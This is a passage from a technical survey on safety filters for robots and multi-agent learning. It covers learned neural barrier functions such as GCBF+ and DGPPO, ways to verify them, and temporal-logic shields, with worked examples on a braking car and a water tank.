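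Reis and colleagues change the function $V$ instead. Their QP can rotate $V$ around the goal while the robot moves, and an extra barrier condition keeps the gradients of $V$ and $h$ from becoming parallel near the obstacle. In their simulations, all trajectories that had ended at the obstacle reached the goal. When the barrier function is convex, the proof rules out equilibria on the edge of the safe set, but not in the interior. It also requires that $V$ not be perfectly round, because rotating a round function has no effect. The method handles one controlled system and a fixed unsafe set, so it does not determine which of two robots should give way.

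In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to break a deadlock by proposing a different action. Xu and colleagues include a penalty for deadlocks in the reward that trains their policies. They also note that modeling a rectangular car as a larger shape can cause deadlocks in narrow lanes, which is another reason to use exact geometry. The higher traffic flow in their tests shows that the filter did not merely stop the cars. However, their theorems do not guarantee that traffic keeps moving, because the certified set includes a roundabout in which every car has stopped at a safe distance. In a jam unlike any in its training, a policy may keep proposing an action that the filter reduces to zero.

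## Barrier functions learned by neural networks

The stopping-distance barrier comes from the simple formula that a braking car obeys. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a drone that has to tilt to change direction, senses only its surroundings and flies among dozens of others. Researchers therefore use a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable parameters, as $h$ and tune its parameters on example states.

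The methods that need no network have limits. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out that the computation required for a sum-of-squares search grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. A backup barrier requires the robot to simulate its backup manoeuvre at every step. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider this difficult for complex systems. Guerrier and colleagues add that designers do not know in advance how large the largest safe set is. A network that takes in all neighbours at once could, in principle, learn that a robot caught between two others is in danger even though each pair looks safe.

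### Training a barrier and a policy together

Training starts with a large sample of states, drawn at random or taken from simulated runs. The program labels some of them safe ($X_s$) and some unsafe ($X_u$), and leaves the rest undecided. It then adjusts two networks, the barrier $h$ and the policy $\pi$, to reduce a loss:

$$\sum_{x\in X_s}\max\big(0,\gamma-h(x)\big)+\sum_{x\in X_u}\max\big(0,\gamma+h(x)\big)+\sum_{h(x)\ge 0}\max\big(0,\gamma-\dot h(x)-\alpha(h(x))\big)+\sigma\sum_x\|\pi(x)-u_{\text{nom}}(x)\|^2.$$

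The first sum penalises the barrier for not being positive at safe states, and the second penalises it for not being negative at unsafe states. The third penalises violations of the barrier condition when the agent follows $\pi$. Qin and colleagues train with these three terms. Garg and colleagues describe the fourth term as a common addition that keeps the policy close to a nominal controller, so that the agents still pursue their goals.

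The third term depends on both networks. Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, and that at some state $h=0.5$ and the policy's action makes $h$ fall at 0.8 per second. The penalty is then $0.01+0.8-0.5=0.31$. Training can reduce it by making the policy brake harder, reshaping $h$, or both.

The small constant $\gamma$ rules out a barrier that equals zero everywhere, a trivial solution that would otherwise have no loss in the first three terms. The safe samples rule out another trivial solution, a function that is negative everywhere. Such a function satisfies the second term and leaves no states where the third applies, but its safe set is empty.

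Labelling is difficult because a state without a collision may still be unrecoverable. For example, the car with 5 m/s² brakes cannot stop before hitting the obstacle if it is 5 metres away and driving at 10 m/s. If the program labels this state safe, the first term requires a positive $h$ there and the second requires a negative $h$ at the collision, so the barrier condition must fail somewhere in between, however long the network is trained. The program should leave such states undecided unless it can determine that they are unrecoverable.

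To label every state correctly, the program would need to know which states are recoverable, which is what it is trying to learn. Garg and colleagues list the usual substitutes: the states where runs start, if the designer knows they are recoverable, or all states beyond some distance from danger. They also warn that the fourth term conflicts with the other three. A policy that stays close to the nominal controller tends to be unsafe, and one that satisfies the barrier condition tends to perform badly.

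After training, many of these systems run the policy alone. This avoids solving a QP at every step, but the barrier is then used only to train the policy, not to check its actions.

### One barrier shared by a thousand agents

Qin and colleagues brought this kind of training to teams in 2021. Agent $i$'s barrier depends on its own state $s_i$ and on its observation $o_i$ of nearby agents, and changes at the rate

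$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_i}\,\frac{ds_i}{dt}+\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial o_i}\,\frac{do_i}{dt}.$$

The second term depends on what the neighbours do. The method trains all agents in one simulation, where the program can evaluate that term, and the agents learn how much to give way instead of being assigned fixed shares of responsibility. If every agent satisfies its own barrier conditions, the whole team is safe. Qin and colleagues compare these conditions to a contract. As with fixed shares, an agent that isn't bound by the conditions can break the guarantee.

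The number of neighbours changes as the agents move, so the method uses a network that accepts any number of neighbours in any order. Qin and colleagues trained the network with 8 agents and ran it with up to 1,024, in simulations of ground robots and drones. They report low collision rates and better results than several learning methods and conventional planners, including an earlier form of multi-agent model predictive shielding.

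At run time, whenever the trained policy's action violated the barrier condition, the program adjusted the action by gradient descent to reduce the violation. Garg and colleagues explain that safety rates are low without this refinement because training can sample only a small part of a large team's state space. They also note a drawback, that an agent has to know its neighbours' actions to calculate $\dot h_i$.

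### Graph barriers

*GCBF+* belongs to a line of work that represents the team as a graph. Each agent is a node, and so is each point where a beam of its LiDAR (a laser scanner) hits an obstacle. An edge joins two nodes if they are within the agent's sensing radius. A graph neural network combines the information along the edges into one barrier value per agent, using an attention mechanism to weight each neighbour. If that weight is zero at the sensing radius, the barrier value doesn't jump when a neighbour comes within range, which the continuous-time proof of invariance requires.

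The first version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), trained the policy for safety alone and switched between it and a nominal controller that steered agents toward the goal. According to the 2024 paper, the switching could cause deadlocks, the agents had to exchange actions for refinement at run time, and the method ignored actuator limits.

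GCBF+ replaces the two controllers with one. It redefines the loss so that safety and goal-reaching no longer conflict, which lets the loss reach zero, and it drops the refinement. To respect the actuator limits, it simulates future motion to estimate which states are recoverable. This gives better "safe" labels than distance does, since it would show that the car 5 metres from the obstacle cannot stop.

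Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ in three two-dimensional and two three-dimensional environments. They trained with 8 agents, or with 8 obstacles in tasks with obstacles, and tested with over 1,000 agents or up to 128 obstacles. The baselines were the 2023 version, a multi-agent reinforcement learning method called InforMARL, model predictive control, and centralised and distributed hand-written barriers. With complex dynamics, GCBF+ outperformed the best hand-written barrier by up to 20% with up to 256 agents, and the learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024 agents. In hardware tests, small Crazyflie drones swapped positions and docked on a moving target.

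The changes to the 2023 version raised the success rate from about 20% to over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, the rate rose from below 10% to over 55%, which still leaves many failures.

### Learning the barrier inside reinforcement learning

GCBF+ requires known dynamics and a nominal controller that can already do the task. Discrete graph CBF proximal policy optimisation, or DGPPO, removed both requirements in 2025. Zhang and colleagues build its barrier from the policy itself. Let $\rho(x)$ be an agent's safety margin at the moment, and let every agent follow the current policy from state $x$. With the sign reversed to match the barriers in earlier sections, the definition is

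$$B(x)=\min_{k\ge 0}\ \rho(x_k),\qquad x_0=x.$$

This is the backup construction with the learned policy in place of full braking. If the margins along a run are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and stay at or above 0.1 afterwards, then $B$ is 0.1 at the first three steps and at least 0.1 at the fourth. Like the backup value, $B$ can't fall while the agents follow the policy, so it satisfies the discrete barrier condition wherever it is nonnegative.

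The construction works for any deterministic policy, although a bad policy yields a small safe set. It also makes finding a barrier similar to predicting the total reward a policy will collect, which reinforcement learning already trains networks to do. DGPPO trains another network to predict the worst margin the policy will reach, from simulated runs, without equations of motion.

The policy update then improves the agents' task performance on sampled steps that satisfy the barrier condition and reduces the violation on steps that don't. A violation at one step therefore doesn't stop the policy from learning the task at others. A variant that optimized for the task only when the entire batch was safe produced safe behavior but performed much worse.

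Exploration requires random actions, but $B$ is defined for a deterministic policy. DGPPO therefore simulates each batch twice, once with random actions to learn the task and once with deterministic actions to learn the barrier, which doubles the data it needs. Learning the barrier from the random runs instead reduced both safety and performance.

The experiments covered seven tasks in three simulators. Depending on the task, the agents drove to assigned goals among obstacles, spread out over several goals, formed a line, pushed a box from the inside or turned a heavy bar. The baselines were InforMARL with various collision penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on violations during training. With three agents, DGPPO had the best task performance among methods with safety rates close to 100%, and it used the same settings throughout. It did similarly well with five and seven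 agents on the line task, the only one where the main experiments varied the team size.

In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues trained DGPPO with 8 agents on the task with assigned goals. All agents stayed safe in tests with 8 agents. In tests with 16 to 512 agents, the safety rate was between 98.2% and 99.2%. At 512 it was 98.5%, so about eight agents per run broke a constraint.

Two further experiments support learning the barrier rather than writing it by hand. On a box-pushing task, the safety rate dropped when the researchers replaced the learned barrier with the plain margin $\rho$, and it was lower still when they constrained the margin without any barrier condition. In the other experiment, a GCBF+ agent stopped behind a large obstacle, while a DGPPO agent drove around it. GCBF+ stays near its nominal controller at each moment, whereas DGPPO minimises the cost of the whole run, and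 waiting behind an obstacle adds substantially to that cost. This single scene is only an illustration, but it agrees with the analysis of stopping points in the previous section.

### From eight agents to any number

Zhang and colleagues prove that one graph barrier can certify a team of any size. In the discrete version of the argument, an agent's barrier depends only on what lies within its sensing radius $R$, and no agent can move further than $\bar d$ in one step. Everything that can affect the agent's next barrier value is therefore within $2R+2\bar d$ of it. As with the pair barriers, only a limited number $\bar N$ of agents fit into that circle. If the barrier condition holds for every arrangement of $\bar N$ agents, it also holds for any larger team.

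However, $\bar N$ can be much larger than the number of agents used in training. In DGPPO's LiDAR tasks, agents have a radius of 0.05 and a sensing radius of 0.5, so more than 300 agents fit into a circle of radius $2R=1$, even if $\bar d$ is ignored. Training with 8 agents cannot come close to covering all arrangements of 300 agents, so the theorem does not explain the results with 512 agents.

A more likely explanation is that the tests kept the density of agents the same as in training, so each agent saw roughly as many neighbours in a large team as in a small one. According to the paper, DGPPO cannot handle significantly higher densities. A warehouse operator could therefore double the number of robots with some confidence only if the floor space doubled too.

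### A learned barrier inside a filter

*FORMULA* (Xie, Zhan and Chin, 2026) again uses the network in a run-time filter. The robots follow a leader in formation through a cluttered area of 10 by 4.5 metres. For each robot, model predictive control plans a short stretch ahead to hold the formation, and a QP then corrects the planned action to satisfy a learned barrier. The network's loss has the same three barrier terms as that of Qin and colleagues. The network first learns to imitate a hand-written distance barrier, then trains on runs produced by a filter that uses such a barrier.

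The baselines were artificial potential fields (which push robots away from obstacles), model predictive control with barrier constraints, and a QP with the hand-written barrier. The table gives the percentage of time steps at which every robot kept the required distance:

| Followers | Potential fields | Predictive control with barrier | QP with distance barrier | FORMULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
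| 2 | 29.7 | 75.5 | 71.7 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 45.6 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
| 8 | 16.9 | 36.1 | 47.9 | 71.6 |

FORMULA ranked first each time, but every figure comes from a single run. The figures also cannot be compared with DGPPO's safety rates, which measure the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run.

The paper claims formal safety guarantees, but its table contradicts this. With eight followers, at least one robot was too close to something in 28% of time steps. The theory assumes each robot has a controller that keeps it in the safe set, but there is no proof that training finds one. The filter also doesn't match how the robots are controlled. Its network takes the robot's position as input, and its constraint multiplies the gradient of $h$ by the action. This is correct for a robot that controls its velocity, but these robots control their acceleration and turning rate. As with the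 plain gap in the car example, a barrier on position alone cannot constrain such actions directly. Some of the violations may come from this mismatch rather than from the network.

### What a low loss does not prove

The barrier theorem requires its condition to hold at every state in the safe set, but the loss covers only a finite sample of states, so even a loss of zero leaves the rest unchecked. In a table of methods, Garg and colleagues list learned certificates as having a safety guarantee in theory but not in practice. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to verify that a neural barrier satisfies the condition everywhere.

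Qin and colleagues address the states between training samples with a statistical bound on how well the conditions carry over to new trajectories. The bound applies only to trajectories drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The deployed policy influences which states the agents visit, so it can lead them away from that distribution. To reduce this mismatch, the researchers repeatedly collect new data with the current policy, and they argue that it becomes negligible once training settles.

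Conformal prediction gives a simple bound of this kind for any trained network. Suppose a designer draws 999 fresh states at random and finds no violation of the barrier condition. The probability that the next state drawn in the same way violates it is then at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over all such experiments. This sounds reassuring, but 512 agents that act ten times a second pass through 5,120 states per second, so the bound allows about five violations every second. To limit the expected number to one per hour, the designer would need about 18 million samples. (A violation of the condition is not yet a collision, but the invariance proof stops there.)

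### Lipschitz arguments and the cost of dimensions

A guarantee without probabilities needs a limit on how much the expression in the barrier condition can change between sampled states. If the expression has Lipschitz constant $L$, it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A condition that holds at a sampled state with a margin of $\gamma$ therefore holds at every state within a distance of $\gamma/L$.

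With $\gamma=0.01$ and $L=1$, every state must be within 0.01 of a sample. If each state variable ranges from 0 to 1, a regular grid needs about 5,000 samples for two variables and 100 million for four. For eight variables, such as the positions and velocities of two robots in a plane, it needs more than $10^{17}$.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer samples by building the barrier around them. The method connects the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and makes the barrier linear on each one. Such a function is equivalent to a neural network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training chooses the barrier's value at each corner directly, so the safety condition can be a hard constraint instead of a penalty.

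In the sign convention used here, each corner $x$ of triangle $i$ must have a sampled action that leads to a next state $x^+$ with

$$h(x^+)\ >\ \gamma_i\,h(x)+b\,L\,c_i.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ corresponds to $1-\lambda$ in the discrete barrier condition, $b$ limits the slope of $h$, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and $c_i$ measures both the size of the triangle and the spread of the actions at its corners. The extra term accounts for possible violations of the condition between the corners. It is 0.06 when $b=1$, $L=1.2$ and $c_i=0.05$. If a triangle is too large for the condition to hold, the method can add samples there.

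The theorem gives a control-invariant set with certainty from recorded transitions, without a model, but it requires a true upper bound on $L$. Strong and colleagues point to methods that estimate this bound from data, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. The paper demonstrates the method on systems with two state variables. The car and its obstacle have two, distance and speed, but a pair of robots in a plane has four even when counting only relative position and velocity.

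### Solvers and bounds on the network's output

If the dynamics are known, a satisfiability solver, which looks for a state that fulfils a list of formulas, can try to prove the condition directly. The designer uses it to search for a safe state at which even the best allowed action lets $h$ fall too fast. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid. If it finds one, the training program can add that state to its samples and train again.

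*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) uses the dReal solver to verify certificates that cover both safety and stability. Verification succeeds on two nonlinear examples, a toy problem and a power converter. Limits on the control input add variables to the solver's problem and slow verification. Omitting these limits to save time is unwise because they are often the reason a candidate barrier fails.

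Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, a verifier can instead treat each linear region of the state space separately. There may be a great many regions, because 128 ReLU units have up to $2^{128}$ combinations of active and inactive units, although far fewer usually occur. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses this class of networks.

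Linear bound propagation checks a whole box of states at once instead of examining each region. It bounds the output of every unit in the network between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between −1 and 1, for example, the output of a ReLU unit lies between 0 and $(z+1)/2$. Carrying these lines through the layers gives upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the box. If the lower bound satisfies the condition, so does every state in the box. If not, the verifier can split the box and repeat.

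The barrier condition also contains the dynamics and the gradient of $h$, which are harder to bound than the network alone. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the nonlinear parts with first-order Taylor expansions and includes the control input. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed tools based on satisfiability solvers and handled significantly larger networks. It may still not scale to larger teams, because more agents mean more state variables, and cutting each of eight variables into ten intervals already gives 100 million boxes.

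*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the decay rate used in verification need not equal the one used in training. Choosing a different rate can make verification easier. Satisfying the discrete condition with any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 proves that the system stays in the safe set, so a barrier that fails the test with $\lambda=0.1$ may pass with $\lambda=0.9$.

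For a graph barrier, these verification methods would have to cover every arrangement of neighbours that an agent can meet. A crowd of 300 agents with four state variables each has 1,200 variables in total. A designer could instead verify a barrier for two robots, which has only a few variables, but the barriers for different pairs could again conflict.

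## How a temporal-logic shield is computed

An algorithm computes a shield's safe set from a finite model, so the designer does not have to guess a function $h$ and then verify it. The designer writes down a safety rule and a model of the environment, and the algorithm finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out this procedure for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In one of their examples, a controller learns to run a hot-water tank on little energy. Once per second it decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry.

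### Writing the rule

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events in discrete time. Its formulas combine simple statements, such as "the valve is open", with operators for time: $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{X}$ "at the next step" and $\mathbf{F}$ "eventually". For a tank that holds 100 litres, the first rule is $\mathbf{G}(0<\text{level}<100)$. The second limits wear on the valve, which must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, this reads

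$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A second formula applies the same rule to opening.

Both rules belong to the safety fragment of LTL. A formula is in this fragment if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, "the tank fills up within a minute" is a safety formula, because if the tank hasn't filled after a minute, nothing that happens later can satisfy the formula. "The tank eventually fills up" is not, because the tank might still fill after any finite wait.

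The valve rule requires memory. At a water level of 50 litres, the controller may close the valve three seconds after opening it, but not one second after. A barrier function of the water level alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

### From the rule to a game

A standard algorithm turns a safety formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one by one and moves to an error state once a violation is certain. The automaton for the valve rule must track the current setting and how many more steps the valve must keep it (two, one or none). If the valve starts closed and free to open, this takes six states plus the error state. When an open valve closes, the automaton moves to "closed, two steps left". If the valve opens again at the next step, the automaton moves to the error state.

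The designer also needs an abstraction, a finite model of how the environment may respond to each action. It must include everything the real environment can do, but it may include more. For the tank, the designer only needs to know that the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The abstraction leaves out how much energy the heater uses at each level. Nobody knows this in advance, and the controller can learn it without endangering the tank.

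Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the automaton, which tracks the rule, with a state of the abstraction, which tracks the environment. The agent chooses the actions, and an opponent chooses among the responses that the abstraction permits. The agent loses if the game ever reaches the automaton's error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

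If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the agent wins automatically. The shield therefore only has to work in environments that match the model. Its guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a leak drains the tank faster than 1 litre per second.

### Solving the game

The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does. Let $C$ be the set of states that do not violate the rule. $W$ is then the largest set that satisfies

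$$W = C\cap\big\{s \mid \exists a\ \forall s':\ s\xrightarrow{a}s' \ \Rightarrow\ s'\in W\big\},$$

where $s\xrightarrow{a}s'$ means that action $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, use this equation in their tool for computing shields. A state belongs to $W$ if it is safe now and at least one action keeps the play in $W$ under every response.

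$W$ appears on both sides, which makes it a fixed point. The equation can have several solutions, including the empty set, so the algorithm looks for the greatest. It starts with $W_0=C$ and repeatedly removes any state from which every action could lead outside the current set. After $k$ rounds, $W_k$ contains the states from which the agent can avoid a violation for $k$ more steps. Because the number of states is finite, the removals eventually stop, and the remaining set is $W$.

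The shield then permits the actions

$$\{a \mid \forall s':\ s\xrightarrow{a}s' \ \Rightarrow\ s'\in W\}.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into $W$. The construction therefore guarantees recursive feasibility, which a barrier filter has only with a suitable $h$. If the starting state is not in $W$, the designer finds out before the machine runs and must relax the rule or change the machine.

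In the water tank, opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. If nobody draws water, this can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can drain, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The algorithm derives both limits by planning ahead, since the rules don't state them.

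### The braking car on a grid

The same computation works for a car that approaches an obstacle on a road divided into cells. The state is the gap $g$ in cells and the speed $v$ in cells per step. At each step, the car first changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves. It cannot reverse, its top speed is 4, and $g\ge 0$ means that it has not hit the obstacle. The table shows the smallest gap that remains in the set after each round:

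| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $W_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $W_2$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| $W_3$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In the first round, a car with speed 4 needs a gap of 3, because even after braking it moves 3 cells. In the second round it needs 5, because it then moves another 2. A fourth round changes nothing, so the iteration stops. The winning region is

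$$g\ \ge\ (v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=\frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

which is the grid version of the stopping distance in the continuous example.

Suppose the car has a gap of 5 and a speed of 2. If it accelerates, its speed becomes 3 and its gap becomes 2, but speed 3 requires a gap of 3, so the shield blocks this action. If it keeps its speed, its gap becomes 3, and speed 2 requires a gap of only 1, so the shield allows this, as well as braking.

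The margin $h=g-v(v-1)/2$ falls from 4 to 2 when the car keeps its speed. A discrete barrier filter with $\lambda=0.25$ would make the car brake, because it would require a margin of at least 3 after the step. The shield corresponds to $\lambda=1$ on the largest safe set, because it requires only that the next state be safe. The car can therefore hold its speed until the gap is 1 cell, when it must brake.

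### Masking before the choice, correcting after it

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. At a gap of 5 and a speed of 2, it leaves "keep speed" and "brake". A post-posed shield replaces a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then carries out the first permitted one. In the same state, an agent that ranks "accelerate" first and "keep speed" second would keep its speed.

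The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) calls the two versions pre-shielding and post-shielding. Pre-shielding is easy to add to popular algorithms that already accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has already been trained.

Both versions are minimally interfering, meaning they block an action only if they have to. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to a violation however well the agent behaves afterwards. Whether a block is necessary therefore depends on the abstraction. If the tank holds 3 litres and nobody is going to draw water, closing the valve is harmless, but the shield blocks it because the abstraction allows an outflow of 1 litre per second.

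The QP in a barrier filter interferes minimally in another sense. It changes the action as little as possible, but its condition may exclude safe actions.

### Putting a continuous system on a grid

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a shield for a real car needs an abstraction with finitely many states. The usual method cuts the state space into rectangular cells. The finite model has a transition from one cell to another if any state in the first can reach any state in the second. This over-approximates the real behaviour, because the model does not record where in the cell the system was. *Uppaal Coshy* includes the theorem that a shield for such a grid is also a shield for the continuous system.

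Over-approximation can make a coarse grid useless. Suppose the grid divides speed into cells 1 m/s wide, and the car can brake at 5 m/s² and acts every 0.1 seconds. Each step of full braking removes 0.5 m/s, so a car at 9.8 m/s slows to 9.3 m/s, which is in the same cell. The finite model therefore contains a run in which the car brakes forever without leaving that cell, and the algorithm finds no safe action for a moving car, however far away the obstacle is. Cells 0.5 m/s wide fix this if standing still has its own cell.

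Working out the transitions is also hard, because each cell contains infinitely many states. For complicated dynamics the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always solve it exactly. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates a regular pattern of starting states for each cell and action, and records which cells the runs reach. This can miss transitions, so the theorem no longer applies.

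They compared the two approaches on a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. To test a sampled shield, they let an agent that acts at random play a million episodes under it:

| Cell width | Method for finding transitions | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
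| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | No violation found |
| 0.01 | Over-approximation, coarse time step | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | Over-approximation, fine time step | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

With too few samples, the shield allowed an action that ended in a violation. The over-approximating method had the opposite problem when its time step was too coarse, rejecting a state from which the player could have kept the ball in motion. At a cell width of 0.02, it could not prove that any safe strategy existed.

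A sampled shield can pass a test and still be incorrect. For an electrical voltage converter, two samples per dimension on a coarse grid produced a shield that showed no violations in testing. With three or four samples on the same grid, the algorithm found transitions that the first model had missed and classified the starting state as unsafe. In the same paper's cruise-control example, where a car follows another that may brake or accelerate at will, the algorithm found no shield on a grid of 190,000 cells, which was too coarse, but found one on a grid of 1.5 million cells.

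The designer can also make an abstraction unsound by leaving out a variable that matters. Brorholt and colleagues recommend omitting a variable only if it always has the same value when the agent acts or merely tracks performance, such as the number of hits so far.

### Bounding the chance of a violation

An absolute shield treats unlikely events as if they were certain. Suppose the brakes of the car on the grid fail in 1% of steps, leaving the speed unchanged. In the worst case they fail at every step, so the shield would never let the car start moving. A probabilistic shield instead limits the chance of a violation within the next $h$ steps.

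Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and let $p_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps. It is 1 in states that violate the rule, $p_0$ is 0 in all others, and otherwise

$$p_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,p_{h-1}(s'),\qquad p_h(s)=\min_a p_h(s,a).$$

The shield permits action $a$ if $p_h(s,a)\le\varepsilon$. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the horizon is finite because an event with a small probability at every step is almost certain to happen eventually. A designer can set the horizon to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

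For example, suppose the car has a gap of 1 and a speed of 1, with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a horizon of several steps. If it brakes now, it collides only if the brakes fail twice in a row, which has probability 0.0001. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the last free cell still moving and then collides if the brakes fail once, which has probability 0.01. The shield therefore allows the car to brake but not to keep its speed.

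The review demonstrates the effect of $\varepsilon$ with a simulated delivery drone flying among buildings. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course, and the horizon is 20 steps. With $\varepsilon=0$, the trained drone flew all the way around a building. With $\varepsilon=0.03$ or $0.05$, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than a drone trained without a shield.

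However, the shield recalculates the risk at every step without counting the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three stages. The last stage fails with a probability of 10% whatever the agent does, and each of the first two offers an optional action with a 10% risk of failure. Suppose the limit is 20%. If the agent takes the optional action at the first stage and is careful afterwards, the total risk is 19%, so the shield permits the action. At the second stage the same calculation again gives 19%, so the shield permits that action too. An agent that takes both optional actions fails with a probability of 27.1%.

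*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable. Könighofer and colleagues also prefer this kind of shield, because one that tracks past risk is hard to compute and blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. This choice is reasonable, but it means that $\varepsilon$ limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run.

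Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can enforce the limit for the whole run without blocking some safe policy. Suppose the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room one action is safe and the other always fails, and the limit is 50%. A policy may choose the failing action in one room but not in both. When an agent in the first room proposes the failing action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Permitting the failing action in both rooms lets some agents fail every time, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit. This conflict does not arise with absolute safety, because the failing action is unacceptable in both rooms.

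Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that are safe but give up some permissiveness. They start by permitting only the safest actions. They then go through a record of past choices and add each one if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. These shields are significantly more permissive than others with the same guarantee, but building them can require a large record. The shield can also change only between episodes, because if it changes after each step, unsafe policies can get through even though every version of the shield is safe. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves a bound for the whole run by restricting the probabilities with which the agent chooses among its actions.

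All these calculations need the probabilities $T$, which designers often have to estimate. One remedy is to give each probability a range and calculate with the worst value in it, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If tests show only that the brakes fail in at most 5% of steps, the risk of braking at a gap of 1 can be as high as 0.0025. This is above the limit of 0.001, so the car has to start braking one cell earlier. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for uncertain probabilities in a similar way when it builds shields for LTL rules.

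### Computing a shield while the agent runs

The algorithms so far examine the whole model before the agent starts. An online shield runs while the agent is acting and examines only the states the agent can reach from its current state within the next few steps. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers this approach. On the grid, a car has at most three actions per step, so looking three steps ahead requires checking at most 27 action sequences, however long the road is.

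A shield whose horizon is too short can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. Each row $W_k$ in the table for the car contains exactly the states that a shield with a horizon of $k$ steps treats as safe. At a speed of 4 and a gap of 5, two steps of braking bring the car to a gap of 0 without a collision, so a shield with a two-step horizon treats this state as safe. But the car still has a speed of 2, and it collides at the third step. A horizon of three steps is enough for this car because its top speed is 4. In a larger system, the designer may not know how many steps ahead the shield must look. Requiring a safe final state, such as standing still, solves this problem for a shield just as it does for a backup barrier.

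### What limits the use of shields

Shields can now handle models with billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far larger ones. The designer can often shrink a model by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes considerable expertise and that reinforcement learning researchers have so far made little use of shields, even though the theory is well developed. Its software connects shields to a widely used interface for training environments.

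A shield depends on its model, however much computing power is available. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera recognises a building. When the agent sees only part of the state, computing good policies is hard or even undecidable, but designers can still build a cautious shield that permits only some of the safe actions. The open questions listed by Könighofer and colleagues include how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep guarantees valid as the world changes.

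Shields, like barrier filters, have difficulty with liveness. A rule that the drone must eventually reach its destination lies outside the safety fragment. A shield can keep arrival possible by blocking actions that would leave too little battery to complete the trip. This can be enough to ensure arrival if the agent keeps exploring every action the shield permits. Otherwise, the shield has to force the drone towards its destination at some point, and any such intervention may come too early, since the drone might have gone there by itself.

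## Shields for several agents

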